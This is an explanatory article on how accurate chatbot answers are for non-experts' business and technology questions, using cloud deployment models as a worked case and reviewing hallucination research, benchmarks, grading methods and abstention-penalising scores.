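# How reliable chatbot answers are on business and technology questions from non-experts, and how their accuracy is checked

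## How a chatbot answers a question and how the answer is marked

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever its user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples, and Google now shows a machine-written answer, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. The part that writes the reply is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives.

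In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million real prompts that users typed to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. About 40% were requests for information. Of those requests, 37% concerned a field where a bad answer can do harm, such as health, money, law or security, and 60% required comparison, advice or judgement rather than a single fact. One user asked how to calculate the VAT on a shopping list in the Philippines. Someone who has to ask that can seldom check the answer unaided, and is in that sense a non-expert, even if they are skilled in other fields. Most evidence about how often chatbots are right therefore comes from researchers, who put many questions to them and mark the answers.

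### Where the answer comes from

In the simplest set-up, the model answers from its training alone, without looking anything up. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text to learn its patterns (pretraining), then adjust it with examples and feedback until it behaves like an assistant (post-training). The model writes its reply to a question one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far.

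Chatbots usually get facts right when the training text repeats them thousands of times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why chatbots have more trouble with rare facts. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that writes can also sort, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, and its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Chatbots probably have the same difficulty with a small software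 vendor's cancellation terms as with birthdays.

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining because they give credit for a lucky guess but none for leaving a question unanswered. Training also stops at a cutoff date, and the model has no information about anything later.

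Web search is meant to fill that gap. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a list of titles with short extracts (snippets). The model may open some of the pages before writing an answer with links. Each step can fail in its own way. *SearchAuditor* (2026) is a method for tracing why long searches by AI agents fail. Its categories of root causes include never reaching the key source, trusting a source without verifying it, neglecting a condition in the question, and answering without evidence.

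In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, on them with its own web search switched on. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches. In a second experiment, they gave Luna and six open-weight configurations (models that anyone can download and run) the same ten search results for each fact. Answers based only on the search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This is a correlation, but a further test also suggests that having the right page helps. On 50 claims about sport, one model endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself and never when the researchers gave it the page. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the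 page in its prompt, so a model can stick to what it learned in training even when it has the correct evidence.

Businesses and public bodies often want a chatbot to answer from their own documents. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and the model then answers from them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a small RAG system to answer questions about scientific papers. It turned the question and every sentence of the papers into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then picked the sentences whose numbers were closest to the question's. It then added key phrases from those sentences to the query and passed up to 60 sentences to the model, with an instruction to use nothing else.

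Retrieval can miss the relevant passage, or the model can fail to recognise it. When the system was asked what type of microphone design a paper described, it replied that the context did not explicitly state it, although the paper's main purpose was to explain that design. The model also does not always follow instructions to use only the retrieved documents, and it sometimes drew on its training when they held no answer. Groundedness is the extent to which the retrieved documents support an answer.

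### Six kinds of error

The most obvious kind of error is a false statement. When asked about "BVI noise", the system built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", but in aeroacoustics it stands for Blade Vortex Interaction.

In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal. This had once been true, but Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Walters and colleagues recorded that Luna ran one search, got 18 results, opened no pages and cited an old article on PayPal's own website.

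An omission is a missing fact, condition or exception that the reader needed to act correctly. Omissions are harder to see because every sentence in the answer may be correct. When one expert asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before deployment, the RAG system correctly named the four measurements but left out the sound level, frequency and equipment used for them. The experts considered the answer misleading without those details, since the measured performance depends on them.

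Chatbots can answer tax and employment questions with rules from the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a trade report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to their clients. They also gave seven models 60 short prompts, in English and in Chinese, about public rules and services without naming a country. When an instruction demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts used US rules. With no added instruction, the share fell to 29.2% for the American models and 16.1% for the Chinese ones, because many replies compared several countries or stayed general. Pressing a chatbot for a short, direct answer seems to make this error more likely. Ceron and colleagues found an unprompted American slant in about 9% of answers to ordinary user questions, most of which have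 little to do with law.

An unsupported source is a citation that does not back the claim or does not exist. For example, the RAG system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

The last kind starts with the user, whose question can contain a false premise that the model can accept. One test prompt in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) asks why GPT-4's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model) reached 10 trillion, which it did not. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models that work through intermediate steps before replying, using false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. The 2025 models left between 26% and 42% of the assumptions unchallenged, and did worse the more firmly the user asserted them. Arena, a site that compares models,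 describes a test by Peter Gostev with 100 nonsensical questions in software, finance and three other fields. Across 88 model configurations of early 2026, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. None of these figures are everyday error rates. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true premises, and that many such tests contain far more false premises than users' questions do.

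In the narrower and more useful sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though public discussion tends to use the word for all of these problems. The narrower sense covers the wrong expansion of BVI and the invented table, but not the missing test conditions. It also fits badly with US tax law given to a Canadian, which may be accurate in every line. Martin-Boyle and colleagues derived 20 error patterns in seven categories from 68 questions and answers, then checked the scheme with ten more scientists. Hallucination was one of the seven categories, and incorrect and incomplete answers were both more common. Some replies contained no factual errors. One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics and got an account of their properties and uses: "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

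Researchers also broaden the term "hallucination" in different ways. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any reply outside the set of acceptable ones, including a reply that ignores an instruction, and even to a true statement that the model reached without proper grounds. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, counts any claim that the supplied sources do not support, even if it is true. Two "hallucination rates" may therefore measure almost entirely different things.

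### Six ways to mark an answer

In expert grading, a specialist reads the answer and judges it. This is the best protection against explanations that are coherent but wrong. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the RAG system described a device that alters light by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The answer sounds right, but a scientist who had written on the subject pointed out that such a device works by diffraction. Experts can also miss problems. Only one of the ten scientists set out to check whether the citations were real. When they used a checklist, at least half found invented details. They also found the 34-question checklist tiring, which limits how many answers anyone can mark this way.

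A cheaper method is to compare the reply with a reference answer, which is a reply or source text chosen in advance. This suits questions with one short answer, but it is only as reliable as the reference. It also doesn't check the rest of the reply or the material behind it. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) describes a system that dated the execution of Louis XVI to 21 January 1793, as the reference did, although another passage it had retrieved said 28 January. Comparing the answer with the reference does not reveal that conflict.

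Markers often grade longer answers with a rubric, a list of points that the answer should contain or avoid, with some points sometimes counting more than others. A rubric for a question about cloud deployment models might require all four types: public, private, community and hybrid. Under an all-pass rule, an answer is correct only if it includes every required point and gets each one right, though softer rules give partial credit. Under either kind of rule, the marker can overlook an error that the rubric does not mention. The checklist that Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up from their first round had no entry for invented equations or technical properties, and both appeared in the second round.

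Claim-by-claim checking splits the reply into single statements and looks for evidence on each. The fact-checking program that Ceron and colleagues used extracts the claims, drops those not worth checking, writes search queries, gathers evidence and gives a verdict. This method can miss omissions, because they leave no claim to check. If the marker consults only the cited page, the result measures groundedness (whether the page supports the claim), not truth. Luna's answer about PayPal, for example, was based on a real company page that was out of date.

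An LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, now does much of this work. It makes marking tens of thousands of answers practical, but it also makes mistakes, so careful studies first test it against people. For the judge that Ceron and colleagues chose, 87% of the cases it flagged matched the human labels, but it caught only 75% of the cases that humans had flagged. The human labels were not fully reliable either. Before discussion, the two annotators' agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sathyanathan and colleagues report a better match between judge and human labels on a simpler task, deciding whether a reply agrees with a claim. Walters and colleagues took a precaution worth copying when marking citations. Their LLM judge could pass an answer, but only a human could fail one on a point that needed judgement.

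User ratings are the easiest evidence to collect but the weakest evidence of correctness, because a thumbs-up only records that someone was satisfied. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which offers a questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot seems to its users, cites evidence that raters favour replies that agree with them. Non-experts have little else to judge by. For example, after the RAG system expanded BVI incorrectly, it gave a consistent technical explanation based on the mistake, and nothing in the wording would have warned a non-expert.

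### What an accuracy figure depends on

A chatbot's percentage of correct answers depends on the questions, the model version, the settings and the marking rule. Changing any one of these can change the percentage considerably.

| Source | Questions | Model and settings | Marking rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | Facts that changed after training | GPT-5.6 Luna, search off | Gives the current value; abstentions left out | 23.3% |
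| Walters and colleagues | Facts that changed after training | GPT-5.6 Luna, search on | Gives the current value; abstentions left out | 93.5% |
| Ceron and colleagues | Users' own single-fact questions | GPT-5.4, search off | Claim-by-claim score from 0 to 1 | 0.890 |
| Ceron and colleagues | Users' own single-fact questions | GPT-5.4, search on | Claim-by-claim score from 0 to 1 | 0.896 |
| Oumi | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | Google AI Overviews, Gemini 3 | Matches the reference answer | 91% |
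| Oumi | SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | Google AI Overviews, Gemini 3 | Matches, and the cited sources support every claim | 39% |

Search added 70 points in the study by Walters and colleagues, who chose facts that the model could not have learned in training. It added almost nothing in the study of users' questions, which dated from 2025 or earlier, so a 2026 model had probably learned most of the answers in training. Whether to switch search on therefore depends on whether the model is likely to have learned the answer already.

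Oumi checked the same answers for accuracy and for whether their links supported them, and only accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article in the Miami Herald for which Oumi ran the test, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Both are fair points about any test of this type, but in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without the search engine.

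Settings that a user may not notice also affect the answers. A free account may run a lighter model than a paid one. For example, OpenAI has opened Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to free users. The required form of the answer matters too. Walters and colleagues asked for a fixed last line, such as "accurate" or "cannot verify", so that a program could mark the answers. In a side test, asking for that line alone cut the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points, so users who ask the same thing in ordinary prose probably get worse answers than the published figures suggest.

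## Answers about cloud deployment models

Someone who runs a small firm might ask a chatbot, "What is the difference between public, private, community and hybrid cloud, and which suits my firm?" The first half has a standard answer, so the chatbot's response is fairly easy to check. The answer to the second half depends on the firm's data, budget and legal duties, which the question doesn't mention.

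### The standard definitions

The most widely used definitions come from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* by Mell and Grance (2011), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-145. Cloud computing, in their definition, gives customers access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, such as servers, storage and applications, which they can take up and give back quickly and with little effort. A cloud has five essential characteristics:

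- Customers can obtain computing power or storage themselves, without dealing with the provider's staff.
- They can reach it over a network from ordinary devices such as phones and laptops.
- The provider pools its equipment and shares it out among several users.
- Capacity grows and shrinks with demand.
- The system measures how much each customer uses.

The cloud deployment model is a separate matter. It describes who may use the infrastructure.

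| Deployment model | Who may use it | Who may own and run it | Where the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The general public | A business, a university, a government body or a combination | On the provider's premises |
| Private | One organisation, often with several units | The organisation, a third party or both | On or off the organisation's premises |
| Community | A specific group of organisations with shared concerns, such as security or compliance | One or more of those organisations, a third party or a combination | On or off their premises |
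| Hybrid | Depends on the clouds it joins | Depends on the clouds it joins | Depends on the clouds it joins |

A hybrid cloud consists of two or more separate clouds, joined by technology that lets data and applications move between them. For example, a firm might run its everyday work on a private cloud and send the overflow to a public one at busy times. A cloud is called public because anyone can become a customer, which doesn't mean the data stored there is open to everyone.

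The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint cloud vocabulary, standard 22123-1. In an earlier edition, ISO/IEC (2021) listed the same four deployment models and distinguished them by how organisations control and share the resources. In the current edition, ISO/IEC (2023) changed the definition of hybrid cloud and added terms for multi-cloud, which ordinarily means buying cloud services from several providers. The vocabulary has since become a European standard, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 22123-1* (2026). Anyone who marks an answer wrong for its definition of hybrid cloud should therefore say which standard they used.

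Microsoft's *An Inconvenient Truth of the NIST Definition of Cloud Computing, SP 800-145* accepts NIST's definitions as the de facto standard in the IT industry, but argues that community cloud is a kind of private cloud and that "hybrid cloud" is a confusing and unnecessary term. The complaint about "hybrid" has some merit, because the other three terms describe who may use a cloud, while "hybrid" describes how several clouds are connected. A chatbot answer that lists only three models could therefore reflect a respectable view, but it would still fail a user who asked about community cloud by name.

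### Four easy mistakes

Four mistakes are easy to make with these definitions, though nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots make them.

Under the NIST definition, a private cloud can sit in another company's data centre, and that company can own and run it. The most tempting mistake is to treat a private cloud as a set of servers in the firm's own building. Being used by only one firm doesn't make an office server a cloud, either. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST 800-145* (Simmon, 2017), a draft guide for NIST, compares a service with the NIST definition to decide whether it counts as cloud. An ordinary office file server would fail that comparison, since adding capacity means buying another disk.

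Training material for technicians may make this mistake more likely. One question in CompTIA's *Cloud+ Practice Test (V4)* asks which deployment model best fits a cloud solution for use "on premises with need-to-know access". The intended answer is presumably "private", which is reasonable here. But someone who has read many such questions could conclude that private clouds are always on premises, and a model trained on them could learn the same error.

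Answers can also confuse deployment models with service models, which describe how much of the system the provider runs. Mell and Grance define three:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS):** the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer installs and controls the operating systems and applications.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS):** the customer controls only its own applications and perhaps some settings, and the provider runs everything underneath.
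- **Software as a service (SaaS):** the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email, and can change a few settings at most.

A firm has to choose both a service model, such as SaaS, and a deployment model, such as a public cloud. Choosing between SaaS and a public cloud is like choosing between a furnished flat and one in a shared building, since a flat can be both. The confusion matters because the service model largely determines who installs security updates. With IaaS, the customer maintains its own operating systems. A firm told only to "use a public cloud" doesn't know whether it must install those updates itself.

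In NIST's sense, a hybrid cloud connects separate clouds so that data and applications can move between them, whether they come from one provider or several. A firm that gets its email from one provider and its accounting software from another does not have a hybrid cloud unless the two are connected in this way. A single provider could supply both halves of a hybrid cloud by running a private cloud for the firm and linking it to the provider's own public cloud.

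The last mistake is leaving out community cloud. This matters most to organisations that share legal duties with others like them, such as clinics, schools or local councils, because the community model is meant for such groups.

### A worked marking example

The following example is constructed, and no chatbot produced it. A clinic with six staff and no IT specialist needs somewhere to keep its patient records. The manager asks the question at the start of this section and gets this answer:

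> A public cloud is open to any customer and runs on equipment at the provider's premises. A private cloud serves only one organisation and runs on servers in that organisation's own building. A community cloud serves a group of organisations with shared concerns, such as compliance rules. A hybrid cloud combines services from several providers. All four let you add capacity when you need it. A private cloud is the best fit if you do not want to share equipment.

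The answer contains eight claims: two each about public and private clouds, one each about community and hybrid clouds, one about capacity and one piece of advice. Six fit the NIST definitions. The other two are wrong because a private cloud does not have to be in the organisation's own building, and using several providers does not make a cloud hybrid. The answer is therefore 75% accurate by a count of correct claims, which software can also do automatically.

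A rubric for the same question might have ten required points:

| Required point | In the answer? |
|---|---|
| Anyone may become a customer of a public cloud | Yes |
| The equipment of a public cloud is on the provider's premises | Yes |
| A private cloud serves one organisation | Yes |
| A private cloud may be off the premises, and a third party may run it | No, the answer contradicts it |
| A community cloud serves organisations with shared concerns | Yes |
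| A hybrid cloud joins separate clouds so that data and applications can move between them | No, the answer contradicts it |
| Customers can add capacity when they need it | Yes |
| The service model is a separate choice | No |
| A firm that wants the infrastructure to itself needs a private cloud | Yes |
| The choice also depends on legal duties, budget and staff | No |

The answer covers 6 of the 10 points, so it fails under the all-pass rule, which a large test of personal finance questions also uses.

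Both percentages depend on the marker's choices. If each sentence counts as one claim, the whole sentence about private clouds is wrong, and the score drops from 75% to 67% (4 of 6). If the rubric leaves out the service model and the firm's circumstances, coverage rises from 60% to 75% (6 of 8). The all-pass rule is less sensitive to these choices here, because the answer fails either way. But it would also fail an answer that was correct throughout and only omitted service models.

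None of the three marks reflects how much harm an error could do. The clinic's manager doesn't want anyone else using the equipment that holds patient records, so the answer ends by recommending a private cloud, which follows from the definitions. But the manager has also just read that a private cloud runs in the organisation's own building, and so concludes that the clinic has to buy a server.

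The clinic puts the server in a back room. Nobody on the staff knows how to install security updates or check that a backup works, and a burglary, flood or criminal attack could destroy the only copy of the records. The server is probably not a cloud at all. A specialist company could have run a private cloud for the clinic in a data centre, or the clinic could have joined others in a community cloud. A records service on a public cloud might also have met the clinic's legal duties. The answer mentioned none of these options.

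The error about hybrid clouds would probably do less damage. If the clinic kept its records with one provider and its email with another, the manager might think it had a hybrid cloud and expect to move the records to the second provider if the first failed. The misunderstanding would cause a problem only if the first provider did fail. A weighted rubric could deduct more points for the error about private clouds, but whoever set the weights would first have to consider a clinic like this one.

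### Multiple-choice tests

No published study appears to have tested how well chatbots explain cloud computing to lay people. The nearest evidence comes from tests on software architecture (the overall design of software systems) and from one study of ordinary conversations. None of these studies measures whether a chatbot would leave out community cloud, ask the clinic about its legal duties or lead the manager to a sensible choice. *CloudEval-YAML*, a benchmark from 2023, tests only whether models can write working configuration files for cloud software.

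*SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) presents the largest of the architecture tests, with 2,154 four-option multiple-choice questions in eight categories, such as quality attributes (speed, availability, security and so on) and architectural styles. The researchers based the categories on two standard textbooks but wrote the questions themselves, sometimes using a language model to lengthen them. The two authors who had not written a question had to approve it. These reviewers accepted 95.6% of the original 2,191 questions without changes, sent 60 back for revision and rejected 37.

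Santilli and colleagues then gave 2,114 of the questions to 11 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Newer models have since overtaken these. With no example questions in the prompt, the models scored between 90.96% and 93.95%, and GPT 5.4 did best. With five solved examples, they scored between 89.31% and 94.23%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

These scores are high, but the task is very different from answering the clinic's question. None of the eight categories is about deployment models, and the questions are written for specialists. One sample question is about how a telecoms company with data centres in five regions should reconcile customers' usage counters after a network failure cuts the regions off from each other. The models could also output only about ten tokens (words or parts of words), which is enough for a letter but not for an explanation.

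The multiple-choice format also rules out two of the four easy mistakes. A model can't omit community cloud when "community" is one of the options, and it can't add a false claim about buildings when it can only reply with a letter. Similarly, Santilli and colleagues consider a good score on their own test a necessary first filter, but not a guarantee of good design advice.

In Santilli and colleagues' test, the models averaged 98.2% on quality attributes but 89.5% on architectural solutions, where they had to choose a design that would meet stated requirements. Across the whole test, the models did worst on the shortest questions, but on architectural solutions they did worst on the longest. There they scored between 89.7% and 100% on questions of up to 134 words, and between 84.2% and 87.8% on those with more than 266 words. The researchers think this is probably because longer questions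 of this kind include more options that are nearly right.

Answering "Which cloud deployment model suits my firm?" also means fitting a design to requirements. A user who describes the firm in detail gives the chatbot the information it needs, but may also make the problem harder. That second point is extrapolated from specialist questions. Leaving out the details would hardly help, since the chatbot would then have to guess them.

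### The same models in free text

Chatbot users get written answers, so it matters whether a model that picks the right option can also write a good explanation. *CAKE* (Adam, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on cloud-native architecture, the design of software that runs on clouds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 200 candidate questions from 85 concepts, and four experts rated them, though one rated only some. Removing 12 questions with a formatting fault left 188 in the benchmark, 130 multiple-choice and 58 free-text.

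Adam and colleagues tested 22 model configurations, most of them small models that a firm could run on its own hardware. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. For the free-text questions, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric.

Sixteen of the 22 configurations scored above 90% on multiple choice. Five models tied for first place at 99.2%, which is one wrong answer in 130, but their free-text scores were quite different:

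| Model | Multiple choice, all topics | Free text, all topics (out of 5) | Multiple choice, cloud deployment | Free text, cloud deployment (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.2% | 4.52 | 100% | 4.2 |
| Mistral 14B | 99.2% | 4.33 | 100% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 99.2% | 4.04 | 100% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 99.2% | 3.77 | 100% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 3.47 | 100% | 3.1 |

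The multiple-choice scores give no reason to prefer any one of these five over the others. Across all 22 configurations, the free-text scores ranged from 1.71 to 4.52.

Multiple-choice and free-text scores can move in opposite directions. When Adam and colleagues had the smallest Mistral model reason step by step before answering, its multiple-choice score fell from 96.9% to 83.8%, while its free-text score rose from 3.54 to 3.96. They suspect the longer reasoning led it to change initially correct answers.

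The multiple-choice scores may also overstate the models' accuracy. Adam and colleagues report that the correct option tended to be the longest, so a model could do well by picking the longest one. But some of the models' wrong answers may come from faults in the questions. The models averaged 85.3% on questions that every expert had given full marks for correctness, and 67.0% on those with an average rating below 4 out of 5.

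The multiple-choice and free-text scores are also only partly comparable. A score of 3.47 out of 5 does not mean that 69% of the answer was correct, and the free-text questions were different, with some about putting a design into practice, which the multiple-choice part didn't cover. The free-text marks come mainly from a single LLM judge. The differences in free-text scores between models that tied on multiple choice are therefore better evidence than the apparent drop from 99.2% to 3.47. The largest models of 2026 were not tested, so the free-text scores probably understate the quality of the answers a paying user gets today.

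Thirty-five of the 188 questions come under "cloud deployment", but their topic differs somewhat from the clinic's question, which is whose cloud to use. Adam and colleagues took their concepts from sources such as Amazon's and Microsoft's guides for cloud architects, which are mostly about how to build and run software on a cloud.

The experts' ratings of question difficulty did not predict how often the models answered correctly (the correlation was −0.11, which could easily be chance). This result carries over to non-experts. A user who assumes the chatbot is right because a question seems basic is relying on a rule that didn't work even for specialists.

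### Long lists of plausible answers

The studies of Hadoop's architecture used only free text, and people rather than a language model wrote the questions. Hadoop is open-source software for handling very large amounts of data, and its file system, HDFS, spreads files over many computers. In the earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Contain Software Architectural Knowledge?* by Soliman and Keim, 14 software engineers first worked out the correct answers for seven parts of HDFS from design documents, source code and developers' discussions. They then asked GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, 236 questions.

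Soliman and Keim used two measures that correspond closely to the percentages in the clinic example. Precision is the share of the points in an answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct points that the answer includes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct points given}}{\text{all points given}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct points given}}{\text{all correct points}}$$

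The clinic's answer would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. GPT-3.5 had almost the same recall, 0.594, but its precision was only 0.395, so about six in ten of the points it gave were wrong. It did best on questions about the system's components and their connections, with a precision of 0.508, compared with 0.333 on questions about how the developers had achieved qualities such as speed or security.

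Most of the wrong points were real techniques or components that did not apply to what was asked. When an engineer asked for the main components of one part of HDFS, GPT-3.5 named several that belong to HDFS but are unrelated to that part. In 87% of its wrong answers to questions about qualities, it gave ways of achieving the quality that the developers had not used in that system. Someone who knew the field but not the system would have found little to object to. The claim that private clouds run in the owner's building is a similar error, because it is true of only some of them.

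In *LLMs for Software Architecture Knowledge*, Soliman, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) put 229 questions from the same collection to seven later models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The 1,603 responses were too many to mark entirely by hand, so a script split each one into separate points and looked for similar wording in the correct answers. Two of the researchers then checked every point the script had marked wrong to find those that were right but used a synonym, such as "parallel processing" for "parallelization".

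As with GPT-3.5, all the models had low precision, and most had higher recall. Soliman and colleagues conclude that the models tend to give every answer that might apply. When asked how the developers had improved the performance of one component, Llama listed ten items, including caching, compression and monitoring. A list like that scores well if the marker only checks whether the required points are present, but a non-expert reader can't tell which items are true.

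The models also gave many of the same wrong answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, were more alike in their wrong points than in their correct ones, and so were the models from Mistral and Meta. A user who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may therefore get the same mistake twice, especially if the same company made both.

These results probably understate how accurately a chatbot would answer the clinic's question. The inner workings of one part of HDFS are rare facts, the kind Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong, whereas thousands of web pages define public and private cloud. The models also answered from their training alone, without the documents that contained the answers. The Hadoop results are more relevant to specific questions, such as whether a particular small provider keeps its backups in another country.

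### Errors in real conversations

All of these questions came from researchers, test-writers or engineers taking part in a study. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, instead studied questions people had typed for their own purposes. They took a public collection of a million conversations and kept only the English ones with exactly two questions and two answers. They also removed unsafe conversations, very short or long questions, and topics mainly about writing stories or code. They then chose 400 of the remaining conversations, containing 800 answers, in proportion to how common each topic was.

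Three people with computing backgrounds independently marked the first 200 conversations for hallucinations, and one of them marked the other 200 alone. Their agreement on the first 200 was moderate (0.591, where 1 is perfect). An answer counted as a hallucination if it conflicted with the facts, the user's request or something said earlier in the conversation. This definition covers answers that are accurate but don't address the request. It doesn't cover omissions alone, so an answer that left out community cloud could have been marked as free of hallucinations.

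Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 25.93% for the topic "Data, AI & Business Technology", 28.13% for "Finance & Investment" and 60% for "Math & Number Problems". GPT-4o generated the business technology label from the most typical words in a cluster of similar questions, including "data", "security", "software", "management" and "company". Questions about cloud computing would fit that topic, but so would questions about many other subjects.

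The hallucination rate for business technology rests on very few cases. It matches 7 hallucinations in 27 cases, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 45%. One more hallucination would have raised the rate to nearly 30%. The ranking of the topics is therefore also unreliable, except perhaps at the extremes.

The models are also very old, since the conversations took place between April and August 2023. Of the 25 models involved, Vicuna-13b, a small open model, accounted for 45.75% of the conversations, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo accounted for 1.25% each. The 25.93% rate therefore describes mostly small, free models from 2023 and shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of a current chatbot. The method is still useful, because real users leave things out and ask vague questions in ways that test-writers seldom imitate. Repeating the study with current models, and with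 markers who also looked for omissions, would much better measure how reliably chatbots answer a clinic manager's questions about the cloud.

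## Fact tests that count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Ren and colleagues had people read 800 answers, which takes too long to repeat for every new model. In an automated fact test, software does most of the reading. Each model answers a fixed set of questions, and an LLM judge compares the replies with reference answers. The models' ranking depends a good deal on how the test scores "I don't know".

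### Why guessing pays

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy (share right) | 60% | 55% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 45 |

Plain accuracy puts model A ahead. If every wrong answer costs a point, model B wins by 45 to 20.

Model A's higher accuracy may come entirely from guessing. Model B got 55 questions right and 10 wrong, and declined to answer 35. If it had guessed at those 35 and got 5 right, it would have matched A's 60 right and 40 wrong. The guesses would have raised B's accuracy by five points and given the user 30 more false answers.

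Kalai and colleagues made this the centre of their argument in September 2025. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit at all for admitting ignorance. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess. The arithmetic is simple. Say a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and declining earns nothing. On average, answering is worth

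$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is more than zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. Under plain accuracy $k$ is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test developers state the required level of confidence in the instructions and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. They want this change made to the tests that are already widely quoted. Adding a separate hallucination test would do less, because a cautious model would still score worse on all the others.

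### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test with a penalty of this kind for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other well-regarded sources, then revised or discarded the poor ones. A draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law could have several answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify the Privy Council case of 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. The remaining questions each have one short answer,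 such as a name, date or number, that is meant to be known only by an expert in the field.

The models answer from memory, without a search engine or documents. Their instructions are to give only the answer and to treat "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each reply one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

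Jackson and colleagues chose this judge because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. Its instructions are not entirely consistent. In their examples, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28. This probably shifts a few replies between the top two grades but turns few right answers into wrong ones.

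The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate uses the same counts but leaves the correct answers out of the denominator:

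$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

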